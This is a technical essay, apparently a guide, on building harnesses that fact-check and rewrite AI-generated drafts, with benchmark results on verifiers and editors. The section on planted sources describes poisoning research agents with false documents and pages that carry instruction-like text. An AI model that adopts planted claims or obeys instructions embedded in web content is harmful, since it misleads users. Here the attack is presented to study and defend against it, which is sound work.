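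In other cases the source is sound but narrower than the claim. SciFact also marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract given as evidence reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported that carriers of one rare mutation had about 2.3 times the odds of breast cancer, although that estimate was uncertain. Other research treats CHEK2 as a known risk gene. The rule that evidence must cover every part of a claim should catch this error if the verifier notices that "CHEK2" covers more than the gene's common variants.

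A citation step therefore can't replace a check of the facts. In Anthropic's system, after the research is complete, a separate agent uses the documents and the report to decide where each citation belongs. This helps readers trace a claim to its source, but a false claim copied from a poor source will get a citation to that source. Even the "factual accuracy" score that Anthropic used to grade the system's reports measured whether claims matched their sources.

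The draft must not count as evidence for itself either. One report that Wang and colleagues tested put the cost of basic AI triage systems at $50,000 to $200,000. The agent found only wider and overlapping ranges and returned "unknown". Wang and colleagues called this a mistake because the original source gave the same range. But the agent's evidence list labels that source "Provided Part", which appears to be the passage from the report under test. If so, the agent was right to return "unknown". Code can prevent this by rejecting any evidence that comes from the draft.

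### When a search finds nothing

Finding no evidence for a claim is different from finding evidence against it, and models often confuse the two. Gao tells the verifier to answer "false" only when the evidence clearly contradicts a claim, yet the sample verdicts treat silence in three different ways:

- "Humans landed on Mars in 1969" was false, partly because the sources gave no indication of a landing.
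- The claim that Apple did not release a smartphone in 1992 was uncertain, because no source addressed it explicitly.
- The claim that no reputable research credits eight cups of coffee a day with a 70% cut in heart disease was true, because a review of the subject didn't report that figure.

The Mars verdict is right. A crewed landing would appear in every history of spaceflight, so its absence is strong evidence that none has happened. The same reasoning applies to an Apple smartphone in 1992, so the verifier was probably too cautious there. It wasn't cautious enough in the coffee example, since one review can't show what all other research has found.

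When a search would probably find support for a claim if it were true, finding none is strong evidence against it. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before the search and *d* the probability that the search would find support if the claim were true. If a search never finds support for a false claim, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]. If *p* is 90%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 8% for an event that any good search would find 99% of the time, but only to about 86% for an obscure detail that a search would find 30% of the time.

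A verifier will rarely know *d*, so a simple rule is safer. The verifier should treat a lack of evidence as contradiction only when the sub-agent can name a complete record that would have to include the fact, such as an official list of election winners. Otherwise, the verdict should be "unverified".

This choice affects many claims. For all nine research systems that Wang and colleagues tested, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones. Reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, averaged 87 checked statements, of which about 4 were wrong and 16 unknown. Counting the unknown statements as false would make the error count almost five times as high.

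The design of a verifier can cause the same confusion. Vinod uses a small model that estimates the probability that a document supports a claim. A score of at least 0.80 means "supported", a score of 0.25 or less means "refuted", and only scores in between trigger a web search. This makes sense if the document is known to address the claim, as in the test collections that Vinod used. In a harness, a document on a different subject would also produce a low score, so a true claim could be marked "refuted" without a web search to correct the mistake.

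Removing Vinod's web search lowered the F1 score on 300 biomedical claims from 66.7% to 62.0%, so the search itself was useful. A harness could keep the small model for finding clear support, search the web for evidence on every claim that lacks it, and return "contradicted" only after finding a passage that conflicts with the claim.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on the 621 test claims in DeepFact-Bench. They scored each checker only on whether it could tell supported claims from unsupported ones. They calculated precision and recall for supported claims, so recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepted.

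| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

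The first four checkers search for snippets. FIRE, a 2025 method, lets the model choose after each search whether to give a verdict or write another query. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking claims.

With a recall of 40.6%, SAFE rejected about 59% of the supported claims. It tended to treat a claim as unsupported when its search didn't find a matching snippet. About 59% of the claims in the test set were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have been right slightly more often than any of the four snippet checkers.

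The published figures imply that SAFE flagged roughly four in five of the unsupported claims, about as many as DeepFact-Eval did with the same model. But only about half of SAFE's flags were correct, compared with about 80% of DeepFact-Eval's. A rewriter acting on SAFE's verdicts would damage about one true sentence for every false one it fixed.

GPT-Researcher had the opposite problem. It accepted almost every supported claim but caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones, because it often counted a document as support just for being on the same topic. With a larger search budget, its accuracy fell slightly to 68.3%. This suggests that what an agent checks for in each document matters more than how many documents it collects.

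The comparison probably exaggerates SAFE's weakness. SAFE judges atomic facts, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any fact in it, so one wrong rejection could make a long, correct sentence count as unsupported. DeepFact-Eval also benefited because experts revised some of the benchmark's labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. Still, its lead over GPT-Researcher was large. When Huang and colleagues resampled the reports to test how much the result depended on a few of them, the 95% confidence interval for the lead was 7 to 23 percentage points.

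Accuracy also depends on the model. DeepFact-Eval scored only 72.5% with Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model, which was still better than GPT-Researcher with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related claims together lowered DeepFact-Eval's accuracy with GPT-4.1 from 83.4% to 76.3%, but cost much less. Even with GPT-5, about one verdict in eight was wrong. In one mistake, DeepFact-Eval checked a sentence that named several question sets used in a study. It confirmed that the study had used them, but missed that the sentence wrongly described one of them, Natural Questions, as requiring several steps of reasoning. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims could have led the verifier to check that detail.

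### Verdicts on the mammography draft

The six claims from the draft about the Swedish screening trial get these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trial included about 106,000 women. | Supported | The published total is 105,934. |
| Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. | Supported | The counts are 338 of 420 and 262 of 355. |
| Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI. | Supported | The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. |
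| AI caused this reduction. | Unverified | The difference was not statistically significant. |
| AI reduced reading workload by two thirds. | Contradicted | Interim results showed a 44% cut. |
| Women in the trial preferred AI-supported screening. | Unverified | The search found nothing either way. |

Code can confirm the percentages in the second and third claims once a sub-agent has found the counts and rates. The sub-agent should also report that the second claim is about detected cancers only.

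The causal claim is "unverified". The trial is a fair test of cause and effect because it assigned the women at random, but its result is too imprecise to show whether AI made a difference. A verifier might read "not statistically significant" as proof that AI had no effect and return "contradicted", which would be the same mistake as treating an empty search as a refutation.

The 44% cut in reading workload is an interim result from the first 80,033 women, but it is enough to mark the workload claim "contradicted", because the figure for the whole trial could not have reached two thirds. Even if AI had removed all reading for the remaining 25,901 women, the overall cut would have been about 58%, assuming that each woman's mammogram would otherwise have taken about the same amount of reading. The sub-agent should still look for a final figure, because the rewriter will need a number to replace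 "two thirds".

This reasoning doesn't work for the women's preference. Researchers running a trial to measure cancer detection may never have asked about it, so the lack of a published answer is almost no evidence of what the women thought.

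## Making the check independent of the draft

A second verifier helps only if it catches false claims that the first one misses. Suppose two verifiers each miss 20% of false claims, and the harness flags every claim that either one rejects. If their misses are independent, only 4% of false claims get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If both miss the same claims, 20% still get through and the second verifier's work is wasted. For a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8, which is about 10% when ρ is 0.4.

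Flagging a claim when either verifier rejects it also increases false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, one verifier caught 80 errors and wrongly flagged 45 true claims. Two independent verifiers of the same quality would catch 96 errors but wrongly flag about 88 true claims, so flag precision would fall from 64% to 52%. Flagging only the claims that both reject would catch 64 errors with about 2 false alarms. Either rule helps less when the verifiers' errors are correlated.

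A checker can make errors similar to the draft's because it has read the draft, because it runs on the same model that wrote the draft or a similar one, or because both rely on the same sources.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A model that can see its own draft tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by having the model answer questions about the draft without seeing it. The method prompts one model in four steps:

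1. The model writes a draft. Asked for politicians born in New York, one model listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
3. It answers the questions: Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

The team tried three versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt that contains only the questions. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. The model was Llama 65B, which is now very old, and it had no search engine.

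| Version | Precision on lists of people | F1 on short factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 0.39 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.46 |
| Two-step | 36% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 0.48 |

Hiding the draft worked better than the joint version in both tests. Separating the questions from each other had no clear further benefit on the lists, but there were only 56 list questions, so the gap between 36% and 32% may be chance. Checking also removed some correct answers. In the two-step version, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

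The questions have to be open for this to work. Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example "When did the Mexican American war start and end?", which leaves out the draft's dates. Asking whether the war lasted from 1846 to 1848 would reveal them. For the mammography draft, the sub-agent's question should likewise be how much reading workload fell, without the figure of two thirds.

Isolated questions can also test something other than the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison in the fourth step with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, answers 1836, and is supposed to detect an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between. A rewriter acting on this supposed inconsistency would damage a correct sentence.

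A harness can avoid both problems by giving the search sub-agent and the verifier different information. The sub-agent gets an open question with enough context to identify the subject. The verifier then gets the evidence, the claim and the sentence it came from, and first decides whether the evidence is about the same fact as the claim. Neither needs the draft's reasoning or another verifier's verdict. DeepFact-Eval, the agent described earlier, reads the whole report instead, which helps it interpret a claim but also exposes it to the report's arguments.

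*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct the same error less often when it is in their own answer than when it is in the user's message, with everything else kept the same. For example, a model might leave 1 + 1 = 3 uncorrected in its own answer but correct it in the user's message. The paper's "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate on the model's own errors to the rate on the user's errors. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. At that average, a model that corrected 90% of the user's errors would correct about 32% of its own. Adding "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, which shows that the models often had the information needed to correct it.

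Natural errors were much harder to catch. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The planted errors were often easy for a model to recognise, but a natural error may reflect something the model doesn't know, which a fresh conversation can't supply.

Evidence from outside the model can make correction more effective. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several tests. One method, Reflexion, has a model criticise its answer and try again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Reflexion lowered average accuracy by about 11 percentage points without external tools and raised it by about 7 with them. Chain-of-Verification, which uses no tools, raised it by about 2. Models trained to reason at length gained little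 from any of the methods, probably because they already check some of their work. Hiding the draft is worth doing because it takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't replace a search.

### How similar different models' errors are

A verifier from another company may still make the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

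Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark a right answer shared by two accurate models as wrong. The models also answered from memory, while a verifier in a harness reads evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on two strong models' background knowledge. Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers as the answer key overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers they shared with that model counted as correct.

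A simple formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of a panel. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose that every judge's score has variance σ². For *k* judges with an average correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of the panel's average is

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ) / *k*.

The average of *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

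n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies. In a task close to a verifier's, each model decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority label counted as right. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation would raise n_eff towards a limit of 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

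The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a harness should not treat a unanimous verdict as proof. Choosing models from different companies did not make the judges independent, since the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

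Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, but Kohli found an n_eff of only 2.67 even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was right 93% of the time but was still equivalent to only two independent votes.

### Why another study found little overlap

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave verifiers one specific requirement and either a long AI-written report or a record of a coding agent's work, and asked whether the work met the requirement. The errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding.

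The studies differ in what they asked, which items they kept and how they measured similarity:

| | Kohli | Peng and colleagues (research reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare two sentences | Check a long report against one requirement |
| Ambiguous items | Included | Removed |
| Judges' error rate | 28% to 36% | 5% to 9% |
| Published measure | Correlation of 0.39 | Overlap of 16.1% |

Overlap and correlation are different measures. If overlap means the share of items both verifiers got wrong among those at least one got wrong, two independent verifiers with error rate *e* will overlap by *e* / (2 − *e*). At an error rate of 7%, that is about 4%, so an overlap of 16.1% is roughly four times the level expected by chance. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which would make three verifiers worth about 2.1 independent votes. By the same conversion, Kohli's judges overlap by about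 42%, compared with 19% by chance.

So the newer study found errors that were less similar, but still not independent. Removing ambiguous items probably helped, because a vague item can mislead every model in the same way. On clear items, the models' habits matter more. Peng and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 as strict about facts and formatting in research reports, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview often accepted partial reasoning and near matches. A builder can use such differences by pairing a strict verifier with a lenient one, but has to measure them on the harness's own task, because on coding GPT-5.4 was the strict model.

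Asking one model for its verdict several times and taking a majority vote helps less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain came within three to five votes. Repetition averages out random variation but leaves the errors the model makes every time.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Many items required a rating on a scale, so some of the shared errors may only reflect a stricter reading than the human raters used.

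This is a problem for harnesses that save money by calling a second model only when the first has low confidence. They never recheck high-confidence mistakes, which the second model would probably repeat. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to inexpensive language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the correct answers. The same caution applies to audits that use a second model as judge, such as the one of Masimov and colleagues' cardiology harness.

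### When a second model helps

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared repeated reviews by one model with reviews by different models. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Over 900 review sessions, Claude reviewed the work in the original conversation or in a new one, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed it separately.

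One review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two Claude reviews in new sessions found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment supports adding a strong second model, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from the model being different.

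Using a weak second model did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 24.0% when it saw the original request, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session. Starting a new session made little difference by itself, since Claude's score of 27.1% in the original conversation was not significantly different. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly lower than a review in a new session.

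Several design problems make the exact figures unreliable:

- A program matched findings to errors by line number and keywords, and Song didn't check its matches by hand. The error descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.
- Claude's three sets of reviews in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The main comparison used the set that found 56. Across all the sets, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.
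- Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because most of its text appeared inside the script that had created the files. The other Claude records have no raw output to check them against.
- The reviewers' F1 scores look low partly because a correct report of an error that Song hadn't planted counted as a false alarm.

A keyword search attributed 187 of the second models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer wrongly said that a tool or feature of the model that wrote the text did not exist. A verifier that relies on memory will make this mistake whenever the draft mentions something newer than the verifier's training data. The verifier needs to search the maker's current documentation before marking such a claim "contradicted".

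### When several sources are really one

Two different models can still reach the same wrong verdict if they read the same wrong page. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) argues that a checker that uses only one search service inherits that service's gaps and ranking. The paper's system uses models from two developers to check news summaries against the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. A third developer's model extracts the claims and rewrites the text.

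Searching in several places doesn't guarantee several sources, because Wikipedia cites news articles and websites copy Wikipedia. Huang points out that several retrieved passages may come from one article. By the formula above, ten copies have a correlation of 1 and count as 10 / (1 + 9), or one vote. For example, the medical news sites that report a 12% fall in interval cancers after the Swedish trial took the figure from the paper in *The Lancet*, so their agreement isn't evidence that AI caused the fall.

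Whether one source is enough depends on the claim. If the draft states what a trial measured, the trial's own paper is the best evidence, and news reports about the trial add nothing. If the draft states that AI screening reduces interval cancers in general, the verifier should look for other trials with different patients.

Independent sources can also all be wrong because they are out of date. After an office changes hands, a hundred older pages will still name the previous holder, even though each author may have checked the name separately. A verifier that counts pages would pick the old name over the correct one on a single recent page. For anything that can change, the harness should compare the date of each source with the period the claim refers to. A recent article may repeat an old figure, so the date of the measurement matters more than the date of the page.

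The draft's own research is another common source of shared errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a newer version of Chain-of-Verification in which a model writes a draft from retrieved documents, turns each claim into a question and answers it from the same documents. The model retrieves more documents only if it has low confidence in an answer, and it flags claims it can't verify. This should catch a draft that misreports its documents. If one of the documents is wrong, however, the model may repeat the error with high confidence and never search elsewhere. This is another reason to search beyond the draft's own sources for every important claim.

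### When a source is planted

Someone may also publish false material deliberately. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how research agents handle such material. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose one false conclusion, confirmed it was false, and prepared documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material the agents could search but kept them off the public web. They tested two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models.

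Without misleading documents, none of the final reports adopted the false conclusion. With one such document available, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more misleading documents made little difference, and the average never rose above 61.0%. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one misleading document and 54% with three. Because the test was designed to include relevant false material, these rates don't estimate how often such agents go wrong in ordinary use.

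Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading when they examined each one separately. Research agents running on three of those models still adopted the false conclusions. This is a strong argument for checking claims one at a time, because a model writing a report may not test each document as carefully.

A document's position in the search results hardly mattered, but its timing did. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the material was present from the first search and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing, when the agent had no more searches in which to discover the problem. Documents that looked like research papers also misled the agents more often than those that looked like forum posts. A sub-agent should therefore look for a paper on the publisher's own site or in a bibliographic database before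 treating it as published research.

Zhu and colleagues then tried two defences on DeerFlow, with three misleading documents available. The first was an instruction to verify evidence during the research. The second was a separate agent that checked each important claim in the finished report and revised the text, much as a verification harness does.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, by model |
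|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% to 57% |
| Checking agent after the research | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The checking agent's effect varied greatly between models. At best it removed about two thirds of the false conclusions, but with Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, it lowered their rate only from 76% to 58%. Using both defences with that model gave a rate of 62%, worse than using either alone.

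The test was difficult for the checking agent because it used the same model as the research agent and searched the same collection, which included misleading documents. It could find a false document again and count it as confirmation. The results therefore measure what a harness can do when the checking agent differs from the research agent only in its context. An agent with a different model and a separate search service might do better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one. On the open web, a separate search service could also return the same planted page.

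### Tracing sources and containing hostile pages

A harness can't tell whether two passages are independent unless it keeps a record of where they came from. For each passage, the sub-agent should store:

- the address, the publisher and the exact wording
- the date of publication, the date of any measurement and the date of the search
- the source that the page itself credits, if it names one

The verifier needs this record along with the text. In an experiment that Huang reviews, labels showing where each passage came from raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. Labels alone don't show a model which source to trust, so the harness also needs rules for using them.

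The first rule is to trace copies to their origin. Code can group passages that share long runs of identical wording, the same unusual figure or the same cited paper. A sub-agent can then follow the credits back to the earliest source and read it. The verifier should count each group as one source. If the earliest page it can find credits nobody and its writer has no first-hand knowledge of the fact, the group is weak evidence.

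A second rule comes from Zhu and colleagues, who instruct their research agents to state a claim that affects the conclusion as fact only if a primary source supports it, or if several reliable sources support it and don't appear to repeat each other. A harness can return "unverified" for claims that fail this test. The rule won't stop a planted document that passes for a primary source, so the sub-agent has to confirm the publication separately. If the document describes a new product, official body or software feature, the sub-agent should also look for that product, body or feature in the official record.

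Some hostile pages contain text that reads like an instruction, meant to direct the model as well as mislead it. Zhu and colleagues didn't test these attacks, so their figures don't show how well a checking agent would resist them. The basic defence is to treat everything on a page as data. The harness should pass page text to the model in a field marked as quoted material, and its prompt should tell the model to take instructions only from the harness.

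Models don't always keep to that boundary, so the harness should also limit the damage. A sub-agent that reads web pages needs permission to search and read, but not to edit the draft, send messages or change the verdicts on other claims. It should return its findings in a fixed format, and code should reject anything else. The verifier can then decide the verdict from short excerpts that code has matched to the page, so most of a hostile page never reaches it.

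## Rewriting the draft after the verdicts

A verdict doesn't settle how to edit the text. If a claim is contradicted, the rewriter can replace the false detail or remove the sentence. If a claim is unverified, the right edit may be anything from one extra word to deletion. A harness therefore needs a rule that links each finding to an edit:

| Verdict | What the research found | Edit |
|---|---|---|
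| Supported | Evidence for the whole claim | Keep the wording |
| Contradicted | A reliable source with the right fact | Correct the detail |
| Contradicted | No reliable replacement | Delete the claim |
| Unverified | Evidence for some cases only | Qualify the claim by naming those cases |
| Unverified | Evidence for a vaguer version | Make the claim less specific |
| Unverified | One identifiable source, or credible sources that disagree | Attribute the claim to whoever makes it |
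| Unverified | Nothing relevant | Delete the claim, or hedge it if readers need it and an error would do little harm |

Correcting a claim saves the most information, but it adds a new fact that can also be wrong. The rewriter should take the replacement from the sub-agent's excerpt, never from memory. Often only a few words need to change. In the altered sentence about Duolingo learners, "the primary factor" would become "one of several factors".

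Qualifying a claim is appropriate when the claim is broader than its evidence. For example, "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" could become "one study found no convincing link between common variants of CHEK2 and breast cancer".

Making a claim less specific can't make it less likely to be true. If Lincoln was born on Sinking Spring Farm in Kentucky, then he was born in Kentucky, so the second statement is at least as probable as the first. But a vague enough statement no longer answers the user's question.

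Attributing a claim turns it into a report of what someone said, which can be true even if the claim is false. Attribution works well when experts disagree, but it shouldn't be used to justify keeping a claim that comes from a poor source, because naming a source makes the claim sound more credible.

### When to delete an unverified claim

Deleting a claim is usually better than hedging it when a mistake would do serious harm. If a false claim does *k* times as much harm as a true one does good, keeping the claim is worthwhile only when its probability of being true exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). For a drug dose with *k* = 19, that threshold is 95%. A hedge reduces the harm only if it changes what the reader does, and a patient who acts on "probably 50 mg" takes the same dose as one who acts on "50 mg".

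Warnings are an exception. If the draft says that two medicines interact dangerously and the search finds nothing, deleting the sentence could do more harm than keeping it. The rewriter should keep the warning, say that the search didn't confirm it, and tell the reader to ask a pharmacist.

An invented citation is another reason to delete a claim. If the sub-agent can't find the cited paper, the model may have made up both the finding and the reference. Changing the sentence to "one study suggests" would still imply that the study exists. The rewriter should remove both the citation and the claim unless a new search finds separate support.

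Deletion is also safest when nothing else in the text depends on the claim. If a later conclusion depends on it, the rewriter has to remove or weaken that conclusion too, or keep the claim and label it as an assumption. If the user asked for the missing fact, the text should say that the search didn't find it, since silently dropping it would leave the question unanswered.

### RARR: changing as little as possible

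An editor could make any text fully supported by replacing it with a page copied from a source. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, therefore judged edits both by how well evidence supports the new text and by how much of the original survives. Their system works on a finished passage:

1. A model writes questions about the passage, such as how often a sleeper's nostrils switch.
2. A program searches Google for each question and selects the most relevant four-sentence extract.
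3. The model compares the answers that the passage and the extract give to the question. If they agree, it changes nothing.
4. If they disagree, the model marks the words to change and rewrites the passage. In the nostril example, "every 45 minutes" becomes "every 2 hours".
5. The program rejects the edit if it changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the passage.

The team's measure of support, called attribution, is the share of sentences that annotators found fully supported by the collected extracts. Preservation is zero if the edit changed the passage's intent. Otherwise it is

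1 − (edit distance / length of the original),

with a minimum of zero. The edit distance is the number of characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the old text to the new one.

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and with the revision step of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. They ran the comparison on passages that PaLM, a 2022 Google model, wrote in answer to factual questions.

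| Editor | Attribution before editing | Attribution after editing | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

EFEC scored highest on attribution partly by cutting passages down to one sentence. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the year the government created the commission and the year it reported. EFEC kept only the year of creation, while RARR changed the reporting year from 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged.

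RARR still left more than half of the sentences without full support. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand, they made every passage fully supported while preserving 88% of the text. RARR falls short of this partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, so it needs a separate rule for deleting them.

RARR's mistakes still show how rewriting can go wrong. In a passage that correctly gave NBC as the network that had aired the series *In the Heat of the Night*, RARR changed NBC to MeTV after finding a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, which shows reruns. In another test, the researchers removed the third step, so that the model edited the passage after every search. It then read that ships' ballast water spreads marine species and rewrote a sentence about how one starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, although the page didn't mention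 that starfish.

RARR also failed to revise a conclusion after correcting the premise it depended on. One passage included the claim that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion.

### FactCorrector: using all the evidence at once

RARR edits after each piece of evidence, so one misleading page can change the text. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects the evidence for every claim before it edits. The system builds a graph whose links show how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim or another passage, then uses the graph to calculate the probability that each claim is true.

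FactCorrector starts every claim at a 50% probability of being true. It labels the claim true if the probability ends above 50%, false if it ends below, and unverified if it stays at exactly 50%. A claim at 51% therefore counts as true, which makes "unverified" a very narrow category. A harness would do better to treat a wider middle range as unverified.

The rewriter receives the false claims with all the evidence linked to them, and a list of unverified claims to remove. The system then scores the new text and keeps it only if a larger share of its claims is supported than before. It repeats the process until the score reaches a target or stops improving.

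On 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the share of supported claims rose from 62–78%, depending on the model, to 84–97% after correction. The average gain was 21 percentage points. The true gain may be smaller, because the same checker and model guided the corrections and scored the results. When models corrected the answers from memory, the share also rose by 17 points, though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit answers in training.

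The system had almost no effect on history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better. Other correction methods made those answers less accurate in 12 of 16 comparisons. A harness should therefore leave a draft alone unless it has specific evidence of an error.

People also reviewed FactCorrector's corrections in 30 cases. It had fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones, and reviewers marked 27.7% of the correct ones as not preserved. The average text had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the system fixed about 1.6 errors per text and lost about 1.2 correct claims. The lost claims weren't necessarily replaced by false ones. The share of supported claims hardly reflects this loss because it counts only the claims that remain.

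### Conformal factuality: deleting claims below a threshold

If the verifier gives each claim a confidence score, the builder has to decide how low a score is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit the error rate on new ones:

1. Collect *n* questions like those the system will face, have the model answer them, and have people label each claim in the answers as true or false.
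2. Score every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto sampled five more answers to each question and counted how many contained the claim. A harness could use its verifier's score instead.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all of its false claims.
4. Sort these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
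5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below the chosen threshold and merge the rest into readable text.

The method guarantees that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

With 50 labelled answers and α = 20%, the builder would choose the 41st-lowest threshold, because 51 × 0.8 is 40.8, which rounds up to 41. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new answer resembles the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold is therefore 41/51, or about 80.4%, and in those cases the method removes every false claim.

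Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, but only around half of the claims remained. For questions people typed into Google, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, but about a quarter of the claims were removed.

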